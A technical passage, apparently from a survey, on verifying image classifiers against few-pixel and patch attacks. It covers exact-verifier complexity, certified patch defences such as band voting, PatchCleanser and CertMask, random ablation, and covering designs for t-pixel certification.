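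Other complete verifiers organise the same search differently. SMT solvers (for "satisfiability modulo theories") look for values that satisfy a logical formula containing arithmetic. In *OccRob*, Guo, Zhou and colleagues (2023) studied attacks that cover part of an image. They found that general-purpose SMT solvers could not handle the straightforward encoding because it contains so many ReLUs, so they used Marabou, an SMT solver built for neural networks. The verifier α,β-CROWN runs branch-and-bound on top of bound propagation. Deng and colleagues tried it in place of the MILP solver Gurobi on the regions that FocusBranch could not prove by other means. With three changeable pixels and their smallest network, which has 384 neurons, α,β-CROWN was ten times slower than Gurobi on average.

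### A region of k pixels as a network with k inputs

The figure $2^u$ ignores the number of free pixels. When only a few are free, most combinations of on and off cannot occur.

Once the analyst fixes every pixel outside the region S, those pixels contribute a constant to each first-layer neuron, and this constant can be added to the bias:

$$z=\Big(b+\sum_{i\notin S}w_i x_i\Big)+\sum_{i\in S}w_i z_i$$

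The result is a network with k inputs that gives the same output as the original everywhere on the region. For example, an MNIST classifier with two free pixels becomes a function on a square. Each first-layer neuron switches on or off along a straight line, and these lines divide the square into pieces. No first-layer neuron switches within a piece, so a network with one hidden layer is linear there.

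The number of pieces follows from adding the lines one at a time. The m-th line crosses at most m − 1 earlier ones, which divide it into at most m segments, and each segment splits one existing piece in two. A hundred lines therefore give at most 1 + (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 5,051 pieces. With k free pixels the lines become flat surfaces of dimension k − 1, and the maximum for n neurons is

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}$$

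For one hidden layer of 100 neurons this gives:

| Free pixels k | Largest number of pieces | Time at 1,000 linear programs per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 0.1 seconds |
| 2 | 5,051 | 5 seconds |
| 3 | 166,751 | 3 minutes |
| 5 | 79,375,496 | 22 hours |
| 10 | 1.9 × 10¹³ | 600 years |
| 100 or more | 2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 4 × 10¹⁹ years |

The count stops growing at k = 100, where every combination of on and off becomes possible. This limit doesn't help in practice, because the maximum is already about 10²⁷ at k = 34, a region size that CoVerD's incomplete verifier usually proved in the measurements above.

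Each pixel in a colour image has three channels, so the exponent is three times the number of free pixels. Three free pixels give nine free inputs, which raises the maximum for the same hidden layer from 166,751 to 2.1 × 10¹².

Further layers multiply the count. On each piece left by the first hidden layer, the inputs of the second layer's neurons are again linear functions of the k pixels, so their switching surfaces can cut that piece into as many parts as before. Two hidden layers of 100 neurons allow up to 5,051², or about 25.5 million, pieces at k = 2, and 6.3 × 10¹⁵ at k = 5. For a network of ℓ layers, of which the last is the output layer, with at most n neurons in each hidden layer, the number of pieces is of the order

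$$n^{(\ell-1)k}$$

One more free input can therefore multiply the work by $n^{\ell-1}$, which is 10,000 for two hidden layers of 100.

### Whether a cleverer algorithm could avoid the count

We can settle any region by solving one linear program on each piece and keeping the lowest margin. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026) show in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that this takes $n^{(\ell-1)k}\cdot\mathrm{poly}(N)$ time, where N is the length of the description of the network and region, and poly(N) is some fixed power of N. They then ask whether any exact method can be fundamentally faster.

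Older results left this open. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and no NP-hard problem has a polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP. Finding a counterexample is one of these quickly checkable problems. The standard argument, described by Wurm (2026) in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, is to guess which neurons are on and then solve one linear program. According to Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, Katz and colleagues had proved this search NP-hard for two layers and several outputs, and Weng and colleagues for one output and any number of layers. Froese, Grillo and Skutella prove it for only two layers and one output, and for every set of inputs that leaves room to move a little in all directions. Guo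 and colleagues proved NP-completeness for occlusions, even when all covered pixels have the same colour.

Standard NP-hardness proofs allow any number of inputs, so they don't rule out an algorithm that is fast whenever few pixels can change. The useful question is therefore how the running time depends on k.

A problem is *fixed-parameter tractable* if some algorithm solves it in $f(k)\cdot N^{c}$ time, where f may be any function and the exponent c does not depend on k. With N = 1,000 and k = 5, an algorithm taking $2^k\cdot N$ steps needs 32,000, while one taking $N^k$ steps needs 10¹⁵. Enumerating pieces is like the second algorithm, because the exponent of N in its running time grows with k.

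The classes W[1], W[2] and so on contain problems that researchers believe are not fixed-parameter tractable. W[t] is based on the problem of deciding whether a logical circuit outputs "true" for some input with exactly k ones. The circuit has bounded depth, and no path through it passes through more than t gates with three or more inputs. A problem is W[t]-hard if every problem in W[t] can be translated into it with a new parameter that depends only on the old one. The Exponential Time Hypothesis is the more specific assumption that no algorithm decides 3-SAT, the satisfiability of logical formulas with three literals per clause, in $2^{o(n)}$ time, where n is the number of variables and o(n) grows more slowly than n.

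Froese and colleagues prove that for every fixed number of layers ℓ ≥ 2, deciding whether a network has a positive output anywhere is W[ℓ−1]-hard in the number of inputs k. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, no algorithm solves this problem in $\rho(k)\cdot N^{o(k)}$ time for any function ρ. If the output is the score of a wrong label minus the score of the right one, a positive value is a successful attack. The time bound also applies to proving that no attack exists, because a complete verifier decides whether one does.

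#### The reduction from multicoloured clique

The proof for two layers starts from a graph problem. Each node has one of k colours, and the task is to find k nodes, one of each colour, such that an edge joins every pair. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, no algorithm solves this problem in a running time whose exponent grows more slowly than k.

The network has one input per colour, and the value of that input stands for the chosen node. Froese and colleagues number the nodes with integers whose pairwise sums all differ, such as 1, 2, 4, 8, 13. For every node with number ω they build a narrow spike out of three ReLUs:

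$$\max\!\big(0,8(x-\omega+\tfrac18)\big)-\max\!\big(0,16(x-\omega)\big)+\max\!\big(0,8(x-\omega-\tfrac18)\big)$$

It equals 1 at x = ω and 0 at a distance of 1/8 or more. A second set of spikes represents the edges. For each pair of colours, a spike takes the sum of the two inputs and equals 1 where that sum corresponds to an edge. All the sums differ, so each one identifies its edge. The network adds up all the spikes.

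Suppose there are three colours and nodes 1, 4 and 13 each have a different one. If edges join every pair, the input (1, 4, 13) scores three points for the nodes and three for the edges, whose endpoints sum to 5, 14 and 17. Without the edge between 4 and 13, the same input scores only 5 points. In general, the maximum score for $k$ colours is $k+\binom{k}{2}$ if the graph contains $k$ nodes of different colours that are all joined to each other, and at least 1 lower if it does not.

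To turn this into a robustness question, let the margin be $k+\binom{k}{2}-\tfrac12$ minus the sum of the spikes. The lowest margin is −½ if the clique exists and at least ½ otherwise. The network has as many inputs as the clique has nodes, so a verifier whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than k would find cliques fast enough to contradict the hypothesis.

#### From unbounded inputs to pixel values

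The main theorem lets inputs take any real value, while pixels lie between 0 and 1. However, Froese and colleagues observe in the proof of a corollary that the problem stays hard when every input lies in [0, M]. For the two-layer construction, M is the cube of the number of nodes. Multiplying the first layer's weights by M shrinks the range to [0, 1] and changes nothing else. The remaining pixels of an image can have weight zero, so the result covers a region of k free pixels in a larger image.

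For deeper networks, the problem reaches higher levels of the hierarchy because the networks can evaluate logical formulas. The k inputs encode which variables are true, the first hidden layer decodes them, and each later layer computes a round of ANDs or ORs. If the number of layers is unlimited, the problem is NP-hard even with one input, because the network can decode many choices from the digits of a single number.

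### How far the theorem reaches

These worst-case results show that for some networks, the exponent in an exact verifier's running time must grow with each extra pixel. Those networks were constructed from spikes that encode a graph, rather than trained to recognise digits. The theorem also leaves open how fast the exponent has to grow. Froese and colleagues list as unsolved whether a running time of $n^{ck}$ with c below 1 is possible. With c = ½, 10¹² steps would fall to a million.

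The continuous range of pixel values also matters. Stored images usually have 256 brightness levels, so a program could try all $256^k$ fillings of a grayscale region, which is formally a fixed-parameter algorithm. This takes 65,536 runs of the network for two pixels and 1.1 × 10¹² for five. For one hidden layer of 100 neurons, counting pieces takes much less computation.

Some evidence suggests that ordinary networks avoid part of the worst case. In *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) proved that the average number of patterns of active neurons in a randomly initialised network is at most the number of neurons raised to the power of the input dimension. In their experiments, the count stayed close to this bound during training, even on tasks designed to increase it. For two hidden layers of 100 neurons and five inputs, the bound is 200⁵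 = 3.2 × 10¹¹, compared with 10²⁰ from the general formula. The exponent no longer depends on depth, but it still grows with the number of inputs. If the result carries over to regions of an image, each extra free pixel can still multiply the number of pieces by roughly the number of neurons.

A verifier does not have to examine all those pieces. In the experiment by Tjeng and colleagues, the solver explored a median of zero cases, so it finished without any search on at least half of the images.

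It is harder to say which property of a network would guarantee that verification is easy. Small and sparse weights do not suffice, because the two-layer construction already has them. Wurm reports a result by Soltanalian that, even with random noise on all the weights, no sound and complete verifier runs in expected polynomial time unless randomised algorithms can solve all NP problems efficiently. Froese and colleagues doubt that any natural assumption keeps the number of pieces small, and say it is unclear whether networks trained on real data would satisfy such an assumption.

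### Solver times and timeouts by number of pixels

The most detailed recent measurements, by Deng and colleagues, are for t-pixel balls, so the number of regions grows along with their size.

The first attempt used Gurobi, a mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) solver, to verify whole t-pixel balls. Encoding the t-pixel limit takes one extra binary variable $c_i$ per pixel. The constraints keep pixel i at its original value if $c_i=0$, let it vary if $c_i=1$, and require $\sum_i c_i\le t$. An MNIST image therefore adds 784 binary variables, and the bounds on every neuron have to hold for all choices of pixels at once.

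For t from 3 to 6, pure MILP verified 1,245 of 1,817 cases on fully connected networks, averaging 58.7 seconds. FocusBranch, which divides the ball before resorting to MILP, verified 1,599 of them, averaging 44.6 seconds. On convolutional networks, pure MILP verified none of the 1,372 cases. This may be due more to size than to convolution, since those networks have between 3,604 and 34,688 neurons and the fully connected ones have at most 1,536. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen report that, among older tools, Calzone also outperforms a MILP-based verifier, and Calzone's successor, CoVerD, outperforms Calzone.

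FocusBranch is itself complete if its MILP solver is, so its unsettled cases are timeouts. Adding up its results over all networks gives:

| t | Cases | Timed out | Share timed out | Verified cases that needed MILP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 954 | 2 | 0.2% | 6.0% |
| 4 | 849 | 10 | 1.2% | 10.1% |
| 5 | 740 | 99 | 13.4% | 8.4% |
| 6 | 646 | 279 | 43.2% | 2.7% |

The time limit was 1,800 seconds, or 3,600 for the largest network. The timeouts include cases that the tool skipped because it predicted they would take more than twice the limit. The largest network and the CIFAR-10 network appear only at t = 3, so the rise at larger t occurs even though the hardest networks are absent. The last column covers only successful runs. Its fall at t = 6 probably means that cases needing many MILP calls timed out, and it is a poor measure of how often the solver would have been needed.

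The CIFAR-10 network gives a rough idea of how much time colour adds. It has 4,852 neurons, only slightly more than the two 4,504-neuron networks for grayscale images. At t = 3, those two took an average of 12.6 and 16.6 seconds per verified image. The CIFAR-10 network took 302 seconds, even though Deng and colleagues ran 50 MILP solvers in parallel instead of five, and one of its five images timed out. CIFAR-10 images also have more pixels, and so 2.2 times as many three-pixel sets, but this explains only a small part of the difference. Deng and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the nine free inputs, which loosen the bounds and give the MILP solver much more to do.

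## Contiguous patches at an unknown position

A patch certificate needs one proof for every position of the patch. In general, a w×h patch fits into a W×H image at

$$(W-w+1)(H-h+1)$$

positions, because its left edge can start in W − w + 1 columns and its top edge in H − h + 1 rows. For a 28×28 image the counts are:

| Patch | Positions | Free pixels at each position | Sets of equally many scattered pixels |
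|---|---|---|---|
| 1×1 | 28² = 784 | 1 | 784 |
| 2×2 | 27² = 729 | 4 | 1.6 × 10¹⁰ |
| 5×5 | 24² = 576 | 25 | 10⁴⁷ |
| 10×10 | 19² = 361 | 100 | 4 × 10¹²⁸ |

A 5×5 patch has 21% fewer possible positions than a 2×2 patch. At a constant 17 milliseconds per check, about what GPUPoly needed in the measurements above, checking every position would take 12 seconds per image for the 2×2 patch and 10 seconds for the 5×5 patch.

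Each position becomes harder to verify as the patch grows. If the weights are of similar size, a first-layer interval is about six times as wide for the 5×5 patch as for the 2×2 patch. For an exact verifier and one hidden layer of 100 neurons, the maximum number of linear pieces per position rises from 4.1 million to 3.6 × 10²³. Fischer, Sprecher and colleagues (2021) showed in *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* that a verifier can save some work by reusing part of one position's proof at another, but Das and colleagues found that the benefit varies widely between networks.

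### Training a network for all positions

The first certified patch defence, by Chiang and colleagues, relies on interval propagation, so the network must be trained to keep its intervals tight. Ordinary training reduces a loss computed from the network's scores. Patch training computes the same loss from the lower bounds on the margins, using the worst bound over all patch positions. The intervals start at zero width and widen gradually during training, which is otherwise unstable.

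On CIFAR-10, a 2×2 patch has 961 possible positions, so each training image needs 961 interval computations each time it is used. Chiang and colleagues also tried using only ten random positions each time. The final certification still covers every position, so the certificates remain valid, but the resulting network is harder to certify.

| Dataset and patch | Accuracy without attack | Certified, all positions | Training hours | Certified, ten random positions | Training hours |
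|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2×2 | 98.5% | 91.5% | 9.3 | 87.7% | 0.3 |
| MNIST, 5×5 | 92.0% | 60.4% | 8.4 | 49.6% | 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 2×2 | 50.9% | 39.9% | 56.4 | 35.6% | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-10, 5×5 | 33.5% | 22.0% | 45.8 | 18.6% | 0.8 |

The second column is for the networks trained on all positions. Training time on CIFAR-10 closely follows the number of positions. The larger patch has 18% fewer positions, and training against it took 19% less time, but certified accuracy fell by almost half.

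The shortcut is useful when the time it saves makes it possible to train a larger network. One such convolutional network reached 51.9% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 for 2×2 patches and 30.3% for 5×5 patches. Training it on all positions would have taken almost 15 days.

Most of the fall in certified accuracy comes from the networks themselves rather than from loose bounds. On MNIST with 5×5 patches, the networks still classified 66.1% of images correctly under attack, and the certificate covered 62.0%. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 29.1% and 24.9%. The attack ran on only 400 images per dataset, but this rough comparison suggests that an exact verifier would have added only about four percentage points on these networks. On unattacked CIFAR-10 images, ordinary training gave 66.5% accuracy, and training to resist 5×5 patches gave about half that.

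Chiang and colleagues also tested shapes that don't fit inside the square used in training. On MNIST, certified accuracy fell from 59.7% for a 5×5 square to 32.4% for a line of 25 pixels. On CIFAR-10, it fell only slightly, from 30.3% to 29.0%.

### Making the position a variable

OccRob, a tool by Guo and colleagues, adds a few layers in front of the classifier. These layers take the patch's position as input and output the covered image, so a verifier can treat the position like any other unknown instead of listing every possible one.

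Let the patch start at row a and have height h. The extra layers compute how far it covers row i:

$$r_i=\max\big(0,\ 1-\max(0,\,a-i)-\max(0,\,i-(a+h-1))\big)$$

If a is a whole number, this equals 1 for rows inside the patch and 0 for all others. The same formula gives a value $c_j$ for each column. A pixel is covered if both its row and its column are, and it then takes the patch's colour μ:

$$s_{ij}=\max(0,\ r_i+c_j-1),\qquad z_{ij}=x_{ij}+s_{ij}(\mu-x_{ij})$$

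These formulas use only sums and ReLUs, so Marabou, the solver behind OccRob, can process the extra layers and the classifier as one network.

Guo and colleagues illustrate this with a 2×2 image whose rows are (0.4, 0.6) and (0.55, 0.72). A black one-pixel patch at row 1, column 2 turns the 0.6 into 0. At row 1.5, the patch covers half of each pixel in the right-hand column, and their values become 0.3 and 0.36. OccRob also handles patches that lie between pixels, which the usual patch model leaves out.

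The construction makes the network larger. For a 28×28 image and a patch of one colour, it adds 952 neurons before the layer that outputs the image, while the medium-sized MNIST classifier in the experiments has only 600. To keep the search manageable, OccRob splits the range of positions into smaller intervals and solves them separately. It also tests the most plausible wrong labels first. Splitting alone made it up to eight times faster on robust images and up to 24 times faster on non-robust ones.

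OccRob can also give each covered pixel its own colour, but only within ±ε of its original value. The average times in seconds on the 600-neuron network were:

| Patch | One fixed colour | Each pixel within ±0.05 | Each pixel within ±0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2×2 | 98.6 | 120.0 | 126.7 |
| 5×5 | 113.0 | 123.5 | 339.8 |
| 10×10 | 78.9 | not tested | not tested |

With one fixed colour, only the patch's two coordinates vary, whatever its size, and the time hardly depends on the size. Some of the drop in time at 10×10 may be because the search can stop early on images with a counterexample. The other two columns average only the robust images. In those columns, the larger patch has 25 free colours instead of four, which almost tripled the time with a range of ±0.4. The number of robust images also fell from 24 out of 30 to eight, and 7.3% of the solver's queries reached their 60-second limit.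 So the time grew much more with how freely the patch's colours could vary than with its area.

Even a change of ±0.4 cannot turn a black pixel white, so an OccRob certificate is weaker than one for a patch that the attacker may fill freely. The largest network Guo and colleagues tested had about 1,300 neurons.

### Votes from bands of the image

Neither approach has scaled to anything near ImageNet, whose images are usually classified at 224×224 pixels. A 32×32 patch covers 2% of such an image and can be placed in 37,249 positions. At each position, 3,072 colour values can vary, as many as a whole CIFAR-10 image contains. Chiang and colleagues thought their defence was unlikely to scale to ImageNet.

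Later defences mostly change the classifier so that the proof no longer has to follow intervals through its layers. *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) classifies an image from narrow vertical bands of width s. One band starts at each column, and bands that run past the right edge continue at the left. For each band, the method replaces the rest of the image with a special value that means "no information", and a neural network votes for a label or abstains. The classifier then outputs the label with the most votes.

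A patch of width m can affect only the bands that overlap it. These start at one of the patch's own m columns or at one of the s − 1 columns to its left, so there are at most m + s − 1 of them. In the worst case, every affected band switches its vote from the winner to the same rival, which reduces the lead by two votes per band. The winner is therefore safe if its lead is at least

$$2(m+s-1)$$

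It needs one more vote if the rival would win a tie. Levine and Feizi break ties by the order of the labels.

For example, suppose a CIFAR-10 image, which has 32 columns, is classified using bands of width 4, and the attacker's patch has width 5. The patch touches at most eight bands, so the winner needs a lead of 16. If 25 bands vote "cat", five vote "dog" and two abstain, the attacker can turn at most eight cat votes into dog votes, and "cat" still wins 17 to 13. If the votes start at 23 to 8, the lead is only 15. The same attack could then make "dog" win 16 to 15, so there is no certificate. The image might still be safe, because nobody has checked whether any patch can change all eight votes.

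The method gets its name from an earlier one that estimates the votes from random parts of the image. Here the classifier can run on every band, which takes 32 runs on CIFAR-10, so the result is exact.

| Dataset and patch | Interval training: certified (no attack) | Band votes: certified (no attack) |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 5×5 | 60.4% (92.0%) | 52.4% (96.5%) |
| CIFAR-10, 5×5 | 30.3% (47.8%) | 57.6% (83.8%) |
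| ImageNet, 42×42 | not feasible | 13.9% (44.6%) |

Bands do worse than intervals on MNIST, probably because many bands of a digit are entirely black and give no information. The option to abstain helps for the same reason. Certified accuracy on the MNIST validation images was 53.2% with this option and at most 22.2% without it.

The vote count also limits the patch size, regardless of training, because a label cannot lead by more votes than there are bands. On ImageNet, Levine and Feizi use bands of width 25, so 2(m + 24) must not exceed 224 and the patch can be at most 88 pixels wide. Consistent with this limit, later tests found that the defence had zero certified accuracy at 96 pixels.

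A weaker guarantee can hold against larger patches. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) certifies that the correct label stays among the classifier's top few predictions. In one ImageNet example, the method guaranteed that the correct label would rank first against a 16-pixel patch, in the top four against a 48-pixel patch, and in the top 11 against an 80-pixel patch.

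### Masking the patch twice

Bands hide most of the image, which limits how accurate the classifier can be. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) hides much less. It moves a blank square mask across the image and classifies each masked copy with an ordinary classifier. The mask positions overlap enough that at least one hides the whole patch, wherever it is.

For an image of side n, a patch of side m and c mask positions along each axis, the step between masks and the side of each mask are

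$$\text{step}=\Big\lceil\frac{n-m+1}{c}\Big\rceil,\qquad \text{side}=m+\text{step}-1$$

For a 224×224 image (n = 224), a 32×32 patch (m = 32) and six mask positions along each axis (c = 6), the step is 33 pixels and each mask is 64×64. This gives 36 masks, although the patch could be in any of 37,249 positions.

The problem is that the defence doesn't know which mask has removed the patch, and the attacker may control the predictions under all the others. A second round of masking resolves this:

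1. The defence classifies all 36 masked copies. If they agree, it returns their label.
2. If they disagree, it takes each copy whose label differs from the majority and adds every mask in turn as a second mask. If all these predictions agree with the copy's label, it returns that label.
3. If no copy passes this test, it returns the majority label of the first round.

The certificate requires only that the classifier gives the correct label, say "dog", on the unattacked image under every pair of masks, including pairs of identical masks. Now suppose an attacker adds a patch. One mask hides it completely, and that masked copy is identical to a masked copy of the original image, so its label is "dog". This rules out a wrong unanimous answer in step 1.

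A wrong label cannot pass step 2 either. If a copy is classified as "cat", one of its second masks hides the patch, and the prediction under that pair of masks is "dog", so the second-round predictions are not all "cat". Step 3 cannot return "cat", because "dog" would then be a minority label in the first round, and the copy without the patch would already have passed step 2 with all its second-round predictions being "dog". The defence therefore returns "dog" for every patch of the assumed size.

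Thirty-six masks, applied singly and in pairs, give 666 different masked images. Checking the certificate requires running the classifier on each one, but it doesn't require bounds, linear programs or knowledge of the classifier's layers. In normal use, an unattacked image usually takes only 36 runs, because the defence stops when all the first-round predictions agree.

A failed check shows that the classifier makes a mistake under some pair of masks, but it does not produce a counterexample, so the image may still be safe. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) applied PatchCleanser to two ordinarily trained sign classifiers, with patches covering 2.4% of the image. PatchCleanser certified only 1.7% and 4.8% of the images, but the defended classifiers got 72.8% and 74.6% right under attack. That attack targeted the undefended classifiers,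 so a better one might do more damage, and each defended classifier's true robustness could be anywhere between its certified accuracy and its accuracy under this attack.

Training the same classifiers on masked images raised the certified share to 53.5% and 60.0%. Accuracy on unattacked signs fell by 0.6 and 2.4 percentage points. The experiment used 2,000 test images and trained each version once, but gains of more than 50 points are too large to be due to chance. The certified shares had been low before because the classifiers could not recognise a partly hidden sign.

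### Certified accuracy and cost on ImageNet

*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest certified accuracies published for ImageNet that year. The table compares them with Xiang and colleagues' measurements for band votes and PatchCleanser. For each masking defence, it shows results with the best classifier tested.

| Defence | Accuracy without attack | Certified, 1% patch | Certified, 2% patch | Certified, 3% patch | Cost per image |
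|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Band votes | 44.4% | 17.7% | 14.0% | 11.2% | 4,740 ms |
| PatchCleanser, 36 masks | 83.9% | 66.4% | 62.1% | 59.0% | 672 ms |
| CertMask | 84.5% | 77.6% | 75.5% | 74.0% | 1,176 classifier runs |

The accuracies without attack are for the versions built for 2% patches. The classifier used in the last two rows is 84.8% accurate without a defense, so masking barely reduces its accuracy.

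The CertMask figures may not be certificates in the same sense. CertMask uses one round of masks, arranged so that six of them hide the patch wherever it is. If the predictions disagree and some label occurs exactly six times, the defence returns that label. Otherwise it returns the most frequent one. Lyu and colleagues prove theorems about where the masks must lie, but these do not establish that the vote recovers the correct label.

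An attacker could defeat the rule without contradicting any of the theorems. Suppose six masks hide the patch, and the classifier labels those copies "dog". If the patch makes it label all but one of the other copies "cat", "dog" has seven votes instead of six and "cat" wins as the most frequent label. Whether some patch can do this depends on the classifier, but a certificate has to rule it out. PatchCleanser's 62.1% for a 2% patch rests on a complete proof. Lyu and colleagues also cite 64.9% for MSGreedyCutout, which they call the most competitive earlier defence based on vision transformers, a type of image classifier.

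CertMask also compares less favourably with PatchCleanser on computation than its description suggests. Lyu and colleagues emphasise that CertMask's classifier runs grow only in proportion to the number of masks, while PatchCleanser's can grow with the square of that number. But their formula gives 42 × 28 = 1,176 masks for a 2% patch, whereas PatchCleanser needs 36 runs on a typical unattacked image and 666 to check a certificate.

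PatchCleanser can also run faster with fewer masks, but the masks have to be larger. Its fastest tested version took 79 milliseconds per image and certified 44.3% of the images for a 2% patch. Several older defences take only 12 to 44 milliseconds but have much lower certified accuracy. *PatchCURE* (2023) offers a framework for trading off certified robustness, ordinary accuracy and computation. *Architecture-agnostic Iterative Black-box Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) reports that band votes need less computation and are more accurate when combined with vision transformers.

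Larger patches still reduce certified accuracy, even though the number of runs stays the same. With 36 masks, Xiang and colleagues report:

| Patch | Positions | Side of each mask | Most of the image that two masks can hide | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32×32 | 37,249 | 64 | 16% | 62.1% |
| 64×64 | 25,921 | 90 | 32% | 46.1% |
| 112×112 | 12,769 | 130 | 65% | 20.5% |

The masks must grow with the patch, and the classifier has to recognise the object from what remains visible. Accuracy on unattacked images stays above 80% even in the last row, because one round of masks is usually enough for these images.

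Giving the attacker more freedom of shape or position has a similar effect. In a test on 500 ImageNet images, PatchCleanser certified 68.2% against a 1% square and 49.8% against any rectangle covering at most 1% of the image. It certified 63.2% against one 2% square, but only 45.8% against two separate 1% squares. With two patches, the classifier has to be correct under every combination of four masks instead of two. Thirty-six masks would give 66,711 different masked images instead of 666, so the computation grows quickly as the attacker's pixels are split among more patches.

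### What the redesigned classifiers guarantee

These certificates apply to the complete system of classifier, masks and voting rule. The classifier used alone remains as vulnerable as before. By contrast, a verifier that bounds margins tests an existing network without altering it. The redesigned systems can use far larger networks, but they run the network dozens or hundreds of times for every image.

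Mask-based proofs depend on the assumed patch size. A patch larger than assumed may not be fully covered by any mask, and the proof then fails. Overestimating the size is safer. When Xiang and colleagues designed the masks for four times the patch's real area, certified accuracy fell gradually and accuracy on unattacked images barely changed.

Certified accuracy is measured on labelled test images. The check requires an unattacked image and its correct label, and neither is available when a classifier in use receives an image that may already contain a patch. Xiang and colleagues state that they do not guarantee individual images in use. *MRCert* (2026) seeks certificates for images that already contain a patch, and tests this with patches of 16 and 32 pixels on a side.

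### Random ablation for scattered pixels

Levine and Feizi had earlier used a similar idea against t-pixel attacks. Their randomized ablation keeps r randomly chosen pixels, hides the rest and asks a classifier for a label. It repeats this many times and returns the most frequent answer. If an image has v pixels, the chance that a random selection includes at least one of the t changed pixels is

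$$\Delta=1-\binom{v-t}{r}\Big/\binom{v}{r}$$

The attacker can influence only those selections. If the correct label wins on more than ½ + Δ of all selections, it still wins on more than half after any attack on t pixels.

The version with the largest typical certificates on MNIST keeps 45 of the 784 pixels. The label needs to win on 55.7% of the selections for t = 1, 71.1% for t = 4, and 94.8% for t = 10. At t = 12, Δ exceeds one half and no certificate is possible. There are about 4 × 10⁷³ selections, so the method has to estimate the winning share from 10,000 to 100,000 samples. The certificate therefore holds with high confidence rather than certainty.

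Chiang and colleagues adapted their interval training to t-pixel attacks and compared it with ablation. Since only t pixels can change, they widen each first-layer interval by only the t largest weights. They then pass the intervals through the rest of the network as usual, without listing any sets of pixels. The table gives certified accuracy.

| t | MNIST, intervals | MNIST, ablation | CIFAR-10, intervals | CIFAR-10, ablation |
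|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.0% | 90.3% | 40.0% | 68.6% |
| 4 | 90.8% | 79.1% | 31.2% | 61.3% |
| 10 | 86.8% | 29.2% | 25.6% | 45.0% |

The interval method does better on MNIST and ablation does better on CIFAR-10, as with patches. The comparison also reflects network size, because the interval method used a small fully connected network and ablation used ResNet-18, a much larger convolutional one.

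## Covering every set of t pixels with larger regions

Random ablation replaces the classifier, and interval training helps only networks trained for it. To certify an ordinary network against changes to any t scattered pixels, a verifier has to rely on region checks, and an MNIST image contains 1.6 × 10¹⁰ sets of four pixels. Calzone, a verifier from 2023, avoids checking them one by one, because a proof for a larger region also covers every set of pixels inside it. One successful check of a 34-pixel region settles

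$$\binom{34}{4}=46{,}376$$

sets of four pixels. If no two regions shared such a set, about 337,000 regions would cover the whole image.

Every set of t pixels must lie inside at least one region, because an attack could succeed by changing the pixels in a set that was left out. Larger regions reduce the number of checks, but the verifier is more likely to fail on each check.

### Covering designs

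In combinatorics, such a collection of regions is called a covering design. *New constructions for covering designs* (Gordon, Kuperberg and Patashnik, 1995) defines a (v, k, t) covering design as a family of k-element subsets of v points, called blocks, such that every t-element subset of the points lies inside at least one block. For a verifier, the points are the image's pixels and each block is a region to check.

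The best-known small example is the Fano plane, with v = 7, k = 3 and t = 2. Its seven blocks are

$$\{1,2,4\},\ \{2,3,5\},\ \{3,4,6\},\ \{4,5,7\},\ \{1,5,6\},\ \{2,6,7\},\ \{1,3,7\}$$

Seven points form 21 pairs, and each block of three points contains three pairs, so any covering needs at least seven blocks. This covering uses exactly seven because every pair occurs in only one block. If an attacker may change two pixels of a seven-pixel image, seven checks of three-pixel regions would replace 21 checks of pairs.

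The Fano plane also gives a covering of an MNIST image, because 784 = 7 × 112 and each point can stand for a group of 112 pixels. Two pixels from different groups lie in the block that contains both groups, and two pixels from the same group lie in every block that contains that group. Seven regions of 336 pixels therefore contain all 306,936 pairs of pixels in the image. This covering is useless in practice, because GPUPoly's success rate on the MNIST network measured earlier had already fallen to 66% at 41 pixels.

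### The Schönheim bound

Gordon and colleagues describe a bound by Schönheim as the best general lower limit on the number of blocks in a covering. The bound follows from counting how many blocks must contain each point.

In the Fano plane, point 1 has to share a block with each of the six other points. A block of three pairs it with only two of them, so point 1 must be in at least three blocks. The same holds for all seven points, so together they appear in blocks at least 21 times. Each block contains three points, so there must be at least seven blocks.

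For larger t, the blocks that contain a given point must, once that point is removed, cover every set of t − 1 other points. This gives a lower limit L that can be computed one step at a time, starting from t = 0:

$$L(v,k,0)=1,\qquad L(v,k,t)=\Big\lceil \tfrac{1}{k}\; v\, L(v-1,\,k-1,\,t-1)\Big\rceil$$

where the brackets round up to the next whole number. For an MNIST image and t = 4, the bound gives the following minimum numbers of blocks. The last column assumes one GPU, 17 milliseconds per check and no failures.

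| Pixels per block | Minimum number of blocks | Time to check each once |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.6 × 10¹⁰ | 8.4 years |
| 10 | 74,674,119 | 15 days |
| 20 | 3,229,296 | 15 hours |
| 34 | 347,981 | 99 minutes |
| 41 | 157,967 | 45 minutes |
| 60 | 32,785 | 9 minutes |
| 99 | 4,625 | 79 seconds |

When the block size k is much larger than t, the number of blocks scales roughly as $(v/k)^t$, so at t = 4, halving the block size multiplies the number of blocks by 16 or more.

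Even the best covering may not reach the bound. With seven points, blocks of four and t = 3, the bound is 11, but results collected by Gordon and Stinson in *Coverings* show that the minimum is 12. For image-sized problems with t of 3 or more, nobody knows the minimum. A theorem by Erdős and Spencer, which Gordon and colleagues cite, guarantees a covering in which each t-set lies in at most $1+\ln\binom{k}{t}$ blocks on average. For 34-pixel blocks and t = 4, this limit is 11.7, so the smallest covering has between 348,000 and about four million blocks.

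### Adaptive block sizes in Calzone

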